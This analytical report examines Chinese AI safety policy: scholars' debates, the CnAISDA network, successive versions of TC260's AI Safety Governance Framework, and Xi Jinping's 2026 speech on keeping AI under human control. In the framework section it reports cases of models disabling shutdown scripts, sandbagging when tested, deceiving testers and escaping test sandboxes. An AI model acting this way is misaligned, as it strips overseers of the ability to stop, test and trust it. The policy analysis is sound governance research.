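Weng Chunlu (翁春露), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, bases his proposals for regulating AI on the idea of an AI "Chernobyl". In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), he argues that Chinese research has treated AI too much like an ordinary social risk. He wants regulators to plan for the worst case, set safety thresholds and require backup systems. He also wants to stop AI from leaving later generations with risks such as energy consumption, "ethical debt" and the disintegration of society.

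In London the scientists used Chernobyl to make a different point, warning that an AI disaster could destroy public trust and waste the technology's benefits. They recalled that the accident ruined the nuclear industry's reputation even though modern reactors are far safer. Xue Lan made much the same argument for early regulation when he explained the science ministry's principles. The argument is useful in China because officials who want growth can accept it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

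Some Chinese scholars distrust the vocabulary of extinction. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS argues that risk assessment is a strategic game because nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest. It says that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. According to the commentary, China calls AI safety a "global public good", meaning that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of risk.

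The scientists in Venice had also called AI safety a public good when they asked countries to share safety research and prepare for emergencies together. A Chinese official who uses the phrase may mean shared work, a fairer distribution of power, or both.

People who recognize that a term serves American companies can still fear what it describes. Xiao Qian (肖茜), deputy director of CISS, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI".

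### CnAISDA and its influence

Many of the same people lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It made its international debut at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Its Chinese name uses "research network" (研究网络) rather than "association", and it brings together existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment names Fu, Yao and Xue as the influential experts at the centre of CnAISDA, and MIRI also lists Zeng among its leaders. All four had signed IDAIS statements by the time of the Paris summit.

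Its connection to the government was unclear at first. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Huo Fupeng (霍福鹏), who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI considers this the first time an official publicly confirmed the connection. The commission's endorsement is valuable because the leadership had given it a coordinating role in AI policy.

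Foreign observers disagree about what the association can do. MIRI counts it among the promising signs. China Media Project is sceptical of such hopes in general, because the Party wants AI as a source of national strength, which puts "serious constraints" on what individual scientists and companies can do. The Carnegie Endowment takes a position between the two. It calls the association's leaders "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until a government takes it up, and traces the association to years of their work. If that is right, the association's influence depends mainly on whom Fu, Yao and Xue already know.

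CnAISDA held its first big public event at the Shanghai conference, a three-hour session on development and safety that was the first of the conference's main sessions to deal explicitly with AI safety. There it released a new version of the companies' safety pledge. Five more companies had signed, bringing the total to 22, and all the signatories now promised to take part in international dialogue and do more to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. But the new text no longer mentioned agents or robots by name, and it did not define the "frontier" risks that companies were supposed to prevent. Companies' descriptions of how they were keeping the pledge were fairly generic. The association could bring Hinton, Bengio and a planning official together, but it had not yet persuaded companies to accept burdensome commitments.

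The same gap appeared at the World Internet Conference that November. Zeng's report there discussed threats to human survival, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, rather than top leaders, were still driving the discussion of extreme risks.

### Whom the signatories represent

Twenty-five people based in China signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. Almost half worked at Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A few came from companies, including Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, but none came from DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose open-weight models developers use worldwide. Only Yao signed all four. The signatories may not represent Chinese AI researchers as a whole, because the organisers invite people who already take the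 subject seriously and those who dismiss it have little reason to attend.

People who attend don't always sign, either. Zhou Bowen was a prominent participant in Shanghai, and his laboratory helped host the meeting. Two of the laboratory's scientists are on the list of signatories, but he is not. He may have had a reason unrelated to the text.

The wider field is hard to measure. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. The monthly count was much higher than in earlier years, but these papers were a tiny part of Chinese AI research. At the 2025 World AI Conference, 16 of more than 100 smaller forums dealt with AI safety and governance, compared with 15 the year before. Concordia AI published a new edition of its survey in July 2026.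 Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, and much of what English-language readers know about Chinese views on AI safety comes through his organisation. Its summaries are careful, but it naturally looks for people who share its concerns.

A survey of AI researchers in China would be better evidence than any list of signatures, but nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of them about extinction or loss of control. The closest survey is from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 28 years among those with a first degree from China and 76 years among those with one from the United States. This suggests that Chinese-trained researchers were, if anything, quicker to take very capable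 AI seriously, though many of them worked abroad and the question was not about danger.

Most students in the 2024 poll at Peking University and Tsinghua rejected the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and about half of those polled were at Yao's university. Students are a poor substitute for his colleagues, but their answers are a reason not to assume that his colleagues share his view.

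People who signed none of the first four statements provide better evidence that the concern has spread. Zheng is an engineer with access to the leadership, Zhou Hui is a lawyer, and Weng studies at the school where the Party trains its officials. Xiao Xi (肖晞), a dean at Jilin University, has written that terrorists could use AI models with their safety training removed to obtain dangerous pathogens. These four work in different fields and cities and disagree about which danger matters most.

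## Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

Officials have included some of the scientists' fears in the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024. The first version listed 26 risks, the last of which was AI that tries to seize control from people. On the first page of version 3.0, published in 2026, TC260 asks whether AI will go beyond human control.

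### A yardstick for regulators

TC260 prepares the framework under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator, with much outside help. CNCERT, the emergency team that later warned OpenClaw's users, organised the work on version 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that this version's acknowledgements include leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, and other institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is therefore roughly what regulators and technical experts, some of whom work for companies that build the models, could agree on.

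The framework is not law, and nobody pays a fine for ignoring it. But Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a "yardstick" (标尺) in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with state television. Wen explained that regulators can use it to assess the companies they supervise, so a careful company will check itself against the framework first.

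A countermeasure in the framework can also become binding in stages. TC260 names a risk and a countermeasure, then plans a technical standard and drafts it with companies. A regulator may later include the standard in a rule. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. By that October, standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary guidance on AI risks from NIST, the American standards agency, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding requirements much faster.

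Labelling is weak evidence of the framework's influence, because the duty to label predates it. The risk grades in version 2.0 are a fairer test because they were new. Ten days after publishing them, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

### From the last risk on the list to a principle

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers loss of control in one sentence. According to its official English text, AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans". Reuters words this more cautiously in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), writing that such behaviour "could not be ruled out".

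TC260 filed this sentence under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the "traditional social order". The heading placed the danger "in the future", and none of the four governance principles at the front of the document covered it. The phrase "loss of control" appears elsewhere in version 1.0, in a passage on finance, energy and self-driving cars, where it means a system failing because of misuse or an attack.

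The principle of preventing loss of control first appeared in version 2.0, on 15 September 2025. TC260 added it to the four older principles as "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). Version 2.0 also changed the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI might now make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it gathered resources, copied itself and sought power. People who expect a slow approach and wait for warning signs might have no time to respond to such a leap.

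TC260 also proposed remedies in version 2.0. In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, it put human control first and asked for a control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

The experts whom Chinese officials chose to explain the change described it in strong terms. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported. Wang's commentary, published on the CAC's own website, listed national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity as the things to protect. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy, and gave as examples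 AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. These experts may have been more enthusiastic than the drafters, but the regulator was at least content for readers to understand the text this way.

Counting how often the phrase "loss of control" appears would exaggerate the change, because TC260 also used it in version 2.0 for a different risk. It warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" concerning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The danger in that case is that terrorists use an AI that is working as instructed to learn what states have kept secret.

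### AI that improves itself

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins by noting that, over the previous year, models had become better at planning long tasks and agents had moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". TC260 names two new dangers that follow from this, automated cyberattacks and the spread of online risks into the physical world. It also writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升的自加速态势), meaning that models help to make better models, which can do the same again. TC260 calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will "exceed human foresight and control" (会否超出人类的预判和掌控).

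TC260 leaves the question open, so this is a warning rather than a forecast. But "already" is a large change, because in version 1.0 the danger was still in the future. Zheng Nanning had used almost the same words about exceeding human forecasts and control at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. He may have influenced the drafters, or the phrase may have become common among people who advise the government. Outside China, Thorbecke (2026) cited the self-accelerating trend in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column urging the United States and China to slow down and to let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

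The principle on loss of control is more concrete than the preface. TC260 calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks such as agents' behaviour going out of control" (智能体行为失控), so *shikong* here clearly refers to the machine's behaviour. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The science ministry's committee had used that wording in 2021, and Xi had used much the same terms two months before version 3.0 came out. TC260 also lists threats to "human survival and development" among those needing prompt action. The corresponding passage of version 1.0 listed only threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights.

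In the paragraph introducing these principles, however, TC260 calls the innovative development of AI the "first priority" (第一要务). It calls preventing risks the "starting point and end point" of the work, which sounds just as important but is harder to apply to a specific decision, such as whether a company should release a model early.

### Inherent, application and secondary risks

TC260 sorts the risks into three classes by origin. Inherent risks (内生) arise from weaknesses in the AI itself, including its model, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks (应用) arise when people use AI wrongly or with bad intentions. Secondary risks (衍生) follow from AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. On the official English contents page, 衍生 is translated as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

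A chatbot that invents a medicine has an inherent fault. If someone uses a working chatbot to write fake prescriptions, that is an application risk. If patients stop visiting doctors and the local clinic closes, the harm is secondary, and it can happen even if the chatbot works properly and nobody intends harm.

The classes matter because each suggests who should fix the problem. A developer can repair a model, the police can catch a swindler, and the closure of clinics is a matter for government. Wen dates the secondary class to version 2.0. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds all three classes in version 1.0 as well, but TC260 used only two headings in that version and put AI's effects on society under application.

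In version 3.0, TC260 places forms of loss of control in all three risk classes. Its introduction to the classes names AI "escaping human control" (脱离人类控制) as a possible secondary risk, alongside changes to the social structure and ethical norms. TC260 lists models that refuse orders as an inherent risk. Under application risks, it warns that an agent with a legitimate task could form the intention to launch a cyberattack, carry it out alone and, in a serious case, cause widespread damage without warning.

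This arrangement makes some sense, because the refusal begins in the model, the attack happens in use, and a world in which people no longer make the decisions would be a change in society. But it also spreads loss of control over three chapters and puts the most extreme outcome in the class that developers can do least about. A company could reasonably conclude that preventing escape from human control is not its responsibility.

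### A model that refuses to shut down

Version 3.0 lists "behaviour deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期) as a risk. TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task. It may also gain access to systems without permission, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities or refuse its user's instructions. A box below the entry gives cases that TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models kept working after being told to stop, and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real systems to improve their scores.

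TC260 names no model or company. The shutdown case closely resembles the experiments on OpenAI's o3. Both American and Chinese systems had escaped by then. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the confines of a test at Britain's AI Security Institute. By leaving out the names, TC260 could warn Chinese developers without embarrassing one of them or suggesting that only American models misbehave.

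According to TC260, such behaviour challenges the "controllability" and "interruptibility" of AI and the validity of safety tests. This is one of the few places in Chinese policy where the meaning of *kekong* (可控, "controllable") is plain, because the pairing with "interruptibility" shows that it means people can stop the system. TC260 also still uses the word in its older, looser sense, in the preface's slogan "safe and controllable" and in its call for a "controllable" environment for trying out new products under supervision.

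TC260 grades the seriousness of a case by factors such as where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is. If an app that marks homework ignored a shutdown command, a few thousand children might get wrong marks. If software that balances a region's electricity supply did the same, the case would deserve a far higher risk grade, even if the underlying model were identical. Wen concludes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the strictness of safety measures should depend on the particular risk, not on a fixed balance between safety and innovation.

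These factors do not include the likelihood of a rebellion, though CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority partly on that basis. Leaving likelihood out is an advantage for rare disasters. But the intelligence factor has a weakness, as TC260's own box shows. If a model hides its abilities during a test, testers will underestimate it and could give it a lower grade and weaker safeguards.

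Under version 3.0, the remedies should match the grade. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that testers should keep changing what they test as the technology changes. Li also said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should check the results, and regulators should review them and carry out spot checks. Any of these checks might detect a model that does not stop when told to, provided that the model behaves in the test as it does in use.

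If they miss it, the operator needs a way to stop the agent. The circuit breaker and one-click control in version 2.0 are meant for this, but the models described in TC260's box had disabled a switch of this kind. A shutdown script is no use if the agent can edit it, so the operator has to keep the switch where the agent can't tamper with it, for example with a cloud provider that can cut off the agent's computing power. Strict permissions would also help protect the switch, and TC260 lists excessive permissions first among the risks of agents.

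Testing is also less advanced than the plan assumes. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Wang did not mention tests for deception or refusal to shut down. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating the dangers of the most advanced models. Thorbecke quotes an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, so even a simple inspection of each would take a lot of work.

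### Nine pages on agents

The appendix on managing the risks of agents fills nine pages of the Chinese text, as many as all of TC260's guidelines for developing, deploying, operating and using AI, and three times as many as the appendix on grades. Wen attributes this emphasis to the shift from chatbots to software that acts. On the early internet, people carried their real-world behaviour into cyberspace, but an agent's behaviour in cyberspace now has effects in the physical world.

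In the main text, TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups: identity and permissions, planning, tool use and memory. Someone might steal an agent's login or plant a false memory in it. The agent might also misunderstand what its user wants or drift away from the task. Most of these are practical dangers that officials warned OpenClaw's users about and TC260 studied in its separate report. The principle on agents' behaviour going out of control could cover any of these risks, from a stolen password to an agent pursuing its own plans.

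TC260 treats robots separately, under "embodied" AI. It warns that in a warehouse or a convoy of driverless vehicles, one machine's loss of control (单体失控, using *shikong* in its everyday sense) could spread until the whole group fails.

### What else is on the list

In version 1.0, TC260 listed AI seizing control as a risk but described it in only 32 words of the official English text, not counting the heading. It used 41 words on the social order, 114 on harmful online content and cognitive warfare, and about 160 on the collection, labelling and leaking of data.

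The same comparison for version 3.0 has to account for the fact that loss of control appears in several places. The contents page of the 48-page Chinese text shows roughly how much space each class of risk receives.

| Class of risk | Pages describing the risks | Pages on technical remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | About 3 | About 2 |
| Application | About 6 | About 3 |
| Secondary | About 2 | About 1 |

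The framework covers escape from human control in about two pages that also describe AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. Loss of control is more prominent in the other classes of risk. The first two boxes in the document are about models that disobey and agents that launch cyberattacks on their own, and TC260 seems to have wanted readers to notice them.

Only one of the 17 inherent risks is about a model that breaks rules to reach its goal. Seven concern data, including training material with false or biased content and the misuse of personal information. TC260 warns twice in this part that a model might produce "illegal information" (违法信息), a category that in China includes political content. It also lists the risk that "certain countries" might cut off the supply of chips and software. Classing this risk as inherent suits a government that wants AI to be controllable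 in the sense of not depending on foreigners, though an American engineer probably wouldn't call export controls a flaw inside an AI system.

TC260's concern about loss of control grew as its whole list of worries became longer and more detailed. In 2024, it wrote vaguely that AI was changing traditional views of employment. A year later, it predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour and added a warning that people who rely on AI might become worse at learning and creating for themselves.

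### A real concern or a long list?

Sheehan and Singer see the changes between the first two versions as a sign that China's AI policy community was increasingly worried about large-scale dangers, including misuse of open models and loss of human control. They still expect control of politically sensitive content, which has driven China's binding AI rules so far, to remain the top priority. They also note that a machine beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control, which gives the leadership its own reason to worry about loss of control.

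They argue that the framework is written mainly for readers in China and is therefore better evidence of what officials think than a document written for diplomats. The CAC released version 2.0 at its annual cybersecurity week, rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, where it would have had a foreign audience. Version 3.0 came out at the same annual event, in Jinan. But TC260 publishes a full English translation, and in version 3.0 it recommends the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai that China proposed, as a place to work on global rules. Chinese and American officials were due to discuss AI later that month, so the drafters must have known that foreigners would read it closely.

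Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the framework as a "toolbox" that lets the CAC keep its influence over AI while avoiding new laws. It calls version 1.0 a declaration and version 2.0 an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life. Version 2.0 is a real improvement, but companies can still ignore it.

TC260's slow progress on guidelines for catastrophic risks supports the sceptics. It called for "consensus-based guidelines" in version 2.0, and a year later it was still proposing to "actively study" such guidelines. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites the version 2.0 call as official recognition that AI could help terrorists build weapons or escape its makers' control. The version of the paper on the forum LessWrong also argues that American leaders will not take Chinese speeches about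 safety seriously while China's leading AI companies are less safe and transparent than even Elon Musk's xAI. It says a binding law at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, would be more convincing.

Both readings can be right, because they answer different questions. A committee can add a danger to a list with almost no effort, so the sentence in version 1.0 is weak evidence of concern. Writing a principle, collecting cases of disobedient models and drafting nine pages on agents took more work, and people who thought the subject frivolous would probably not have bothered. That work is reasonable evidence that the experts who advise the CAC are concerned, but it doesn't show that officials would delay a profitable Chinese model over that concern.

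### Rules and standards by late 2026

So far, the firmest duties concern matters other than loss of control. Standards for labelling AI-generated content and rules on AI companions are in force. AI Safety in China describes a proposal by scholars at Nanjing University for a short "basic law" on AI that would leave the details to later regulations. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

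Guidelines for agents, which the CAC issued jointly with other authorities in May 2026, address control more directly. They say developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision on an agent's autonomous choices to the user. The guidelines turn parts of the framework into instructions for a particular type of product, but an instruction to improve is hard to enforce without a standard for how much improvement is enough.

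The authorities have begun to build some of the tests that such a standard would need. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes a state-led benchmark for large models, a common set of tests that would let regulators compare them. The concerns it reports are data leaks and invented answers, which are easier to measure than a tendency to avoid shutdown.

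Courts may give the framework some force before lawmakers do. In an opinion on liability for AI, the Supreme People's Court held that a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, adds that, according to the official commentary, the more autonomous the AI is, the more care its developers and providers owe compared with its users. The standard is stricter for robots.

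This moves some of the responsibility away from users, who bore most of it in the OpenClaw warnings. It also gives judges a reason to ask what a careful provider would have done. If an agent ignored a command to stop and emptied a customer's account, the customer's lawyer could point out that TC260 had described this danger in September 2026 and had recommended circuit breakers a year earlier. A judge could reject that argument, but the company would struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

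## Xi Jinping's 2026 speech on AI

Part of version 3.0 closely follows a speech that Xi Jinping gave two months earlier. On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai with his first keynote in the event's nine years. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, along with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Xi's fullest remarks on AI had previously come from Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of those, as Rebecca Arcesati points out in the DigiChina forum. The government published the WAIC speech in full in Chinese and English, as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), so readers can compare what it told the two audiences.

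### Four questions and four points

Xi listed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, then asked four questions. The first, in the official English, was "How to get along with thinking machines?" The others were how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit while the divide keeps widening.

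A translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism is closer to the Chinese of the first question, which asks how humans are to get along with machines "when machines begin to think". The verb, 相处 (*xiangchu*), is an everyday one for getting along with colleagues or in-laws, and the theme of the conference was "intelligent partners" (智能伙伴). Xi's answer was cooler. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" (人类的可信工具), which doesn't imply the kind of relationship that 相处 does. He did mention human–machine collaboration, but he used 共生 (symbiosis) only once, to describe companies and other organisations thriving together in China's AI industry. The speech offers little support for Zeng Yi's view that people and machines should work out their values together.

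Xi then made four points. He began with growth, urging countries to encourage open source and to use AI in every industry. His second point, on risk, contains most of what he said about control. In the third, he said AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. In the fourth, he called for a global framework based on consensus, an important role for the UN, and help for developing countries, so that AI does not create a new "historical injustice".

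Under the third point he also said that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. The phrase is a Party formula for a fixed list of values, though an engineer might take it to mean alignment. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative gives the list as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Governments can all accept the list because each decides for itself what the words mean, so it gives little guidance to someone training a model.

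### The sentences on control

The second point is only five sentences long in the official English version. Xi asked for AI to be "secure and controllable", called it a trusted tool, and mentioned the inherent and secondary risks that TC260 also distinguishes. He then called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He also asked countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others.

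He returned to control twice later in the speech. The table compares the Chinese of the main sentences with the official English.

| Chinese | Official English | A closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" | The same |
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | Insists on giving equal weight to development and safety/security |
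| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | Safe/secure, reliable and controllable |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | The more promptly must measures against loss of control be improved |

The translators rendered the most important phrase, on human control, exactly. The translation in the second row is less accurate. In Chinese, Xi gives development and safety equal weight, but the English version emphasizes only safety and security, so foreign readers see a stronger commitment to safety than Chinese readers do. The translators knew the usual English for 并重, since the same formula appears as "equal emphasis on development and security" in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). They may just have wanted a smoother sentence in 2026, but their wording describes a different policy.

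The last row is half of a Chinese construction meaning "the more … the more". Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law has the same structure. Xi also said in the same sentence that officials must gauge the degree (尺度) of regulation more precisely. In Chinese policy language, this can be a warning against too much regulation as well as too little. The official English version has only "precise and effective".

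Neither text explains who might lose control, or of what. Arcesati thinks *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") probably refers here to AI systems misbehaving. The context supports this, because Xi had just discussed the speed of the technology and had earlier asked for AI itself to stay under human control.

In one paragraph, Xi used the word *anquan* for controllable AI, for the bottom line that countries must hold and for the security of nations. The objection about national security is therefore less of a change of subject in Chinese than it can seem to someone who thinks of "AI safety" as a separate field. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, call the objection a longstanding Chinese complaint and connect it to the American-led restrictions that keep advanced technology from China.

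### From a wild horse to a fine steed

Chinese officials had been trying out metaphors for AI for three years. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that regulation was needed to prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". According to MIRI's memo, he also wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The usual Chinese expression for such a horse, 脱缰野马, describes one that has slipped its reins, has no rider and needs to be caught.

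In the Global AI Governance Initiative that October, China asked countries to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. It also opposed using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. It therefore wanted controls on powerful states and their companies as well as on AI itself.

Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang blamed governments more openly at Davos in January 2025. He said that if countries continued their "reckless competition", they would meet a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He hoped that rules made under the UN would turn AI into Ali Baba's treasure cave rather than Pandora's box. Both are harmless until someone opens them, so these images put the responsibility on people.

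Xi's disputed remark to the Politburo about *shikong* followed in January 2026. On 8 July, nine days before the Shanghai speech, he told a meeting of China's scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The "double-edged sword" is a stock metaphor and weak evidence for such a shift, but "increasingly evident" does describe the present.

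In Shanghai, Xi used the horse metaphor again, saying that China keeps improving its laws and ethical rules so that AI, "this fine steed", runs both fast and steadily. The Chinese term, 千里马, means a horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day. Unlike Zhang's wild horse, Xi's is valuable and already has a rider, who wants it to go faster.

The rider in that sentence is China, since China makes the rules. Elsewhere in the speech, Xi wanted humans to keep control and "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI. Chinese control could conflict with international consensus. If Chinese regulators approved a model that most other governments thought dangerous, the speech would offer no way of deciding who should have control.

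A horse also has a will of its own but can't outthink its rider. Officials who picture AI as a horse will look for better controls, such as laws, permissions and a stop button. These may be enough for the agents of 2026, but Andrew Yao and Zeng worry about a machine that understands the controls better than the people using them.

### Misbehaving machines, lazy minds or foreign friends

Specialists disagree about what prompted the warnings. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told DigiChina that safety used to come at the end of Chinese leaders' remarks or get only a dutiful mention. Lu thinks the leaders saw the danger as distant while Chinese models lagged behind, and began to take it more seriously as the models caught up. Arcesati thinks Xi's mention of inherent risks might show concern about flaws in how models are built, but finds it unclear whether the leaders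 worry about alignment as foreign specialists understand it.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes very different impressions from two visitors to the conference. Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and repeats a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts near the regulators told him that safety still meant security and control of information. He found loss of control "largely absent" from the priorities of the laboratories, which treated safety as a matter of compliance. He advises foreigners to propose cooperating against hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons instead.

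Triolo was mainly describing China's safety institutes and Graylin was describing its companies, so both could be right. Graylin's account better describes what developers were doing that week. But only two months later, TC260 wrote a principle about agents going out of control, so at least one part of the government was thinking similarly to Xi.

An essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, suggests a broader worry. Its title means "Let technology forever remain a tool of humans", and it is signed Wen Ping (2026), a pen name for official commentary. Sinocism dates it to 15 July. It is almost certainly the essay that Arcesati says came out the day before the speech. Arcesati takes that essay as a sign of "a wider definition of human control", which includes human judgement and power.

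Wen asks whether people will give up independent judgement and submit to an algorithm's output, and whether their work will be reduced to labelling data for machines. The gravest danger in the essay is that AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question it. Wen relies on the authority of Marx, for whom machines extend human abilities and should not be alienated (异化) into a force that dominates people. Wen does not quote any engineers or describe a machine that refuses to shut down. Wen blames the worship of algorithms on Western "instrumental rationalism" and looks for a remedy in Chinese classics, including the story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox so well that he no longer needs to look at it.

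The practical remedies are laws, ethics reviews at every stage of a product's life, penalties for companies that abuse the technology, and education that helps people see through recommendation algorithms. These would partly address the danger Wen describes. But the essay holds platforms and developers responsible and doesn't discuss algorithms the state uses, which citizens may find at least as hard to question.

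*People's Daily* took a similar view after the speech, in a series on Xi's four questions. The reporter Wang Meihua (2026) treated the ethics question as one about students who let AI do their homework. Wang wrote that taking the conclusion without the effort is like eating bread that someone else has chewed. This worry is much closer to Hao Jingfang's fear that people will become like computers than to concerns about self-replicating AI.

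Other contributors to the DigiChina forum paid more attention to the foreign guests. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks that lines about the diversity of civilisations were meant for countries without a leading AI laboratory, which is most of the world, and not for Washington. Costigan doubts that China would live up to those lines, and cites Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones. Lu links the warnings to this audience, because a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares other people's concerns.

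The warnings don't seem to have been only for foreigners, though, since Xi gave one to Chinese scientists the week before, and *Qiushi* is written for Party members. The wish to lead explains the setting of the speech better than it explains the worry. The message may also be meant to reassure people in China. China Media Project interprets a later Party article as a promise to the Chinese public that the leadership will keep AI beneficial, safe and equitable.

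### WAICO and the offer to developing countries

Xi told the conference that AI should be a symphony and not one country's solo. He made several offers of cooperation, none of which has much to do with controlling advanced AI. China would provide a total of 5,000 places over five years on training courses and seminars for developing countries. It would also set up centres for applying AI with six groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries to use MAZU, a weather-warning system.

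The main achievement Xi could point to was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it at the previous year's conference, and he had promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 as a supplier of public goods. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next day Xinhua ran a grander headline, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan joined, but no major Western democracy signed. Graylin also lists Brazil and Serbia among the reported members.

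WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and is open to all countries. Its stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The fuller description in *People's Daily* is mostly about helping developing countries catch up while respecting each member's sovereignty. This focus on development suits governments that want engineers and computing power, but the emphasis on sovereignty would make intrusive inspections of a member's laboratories difficult.

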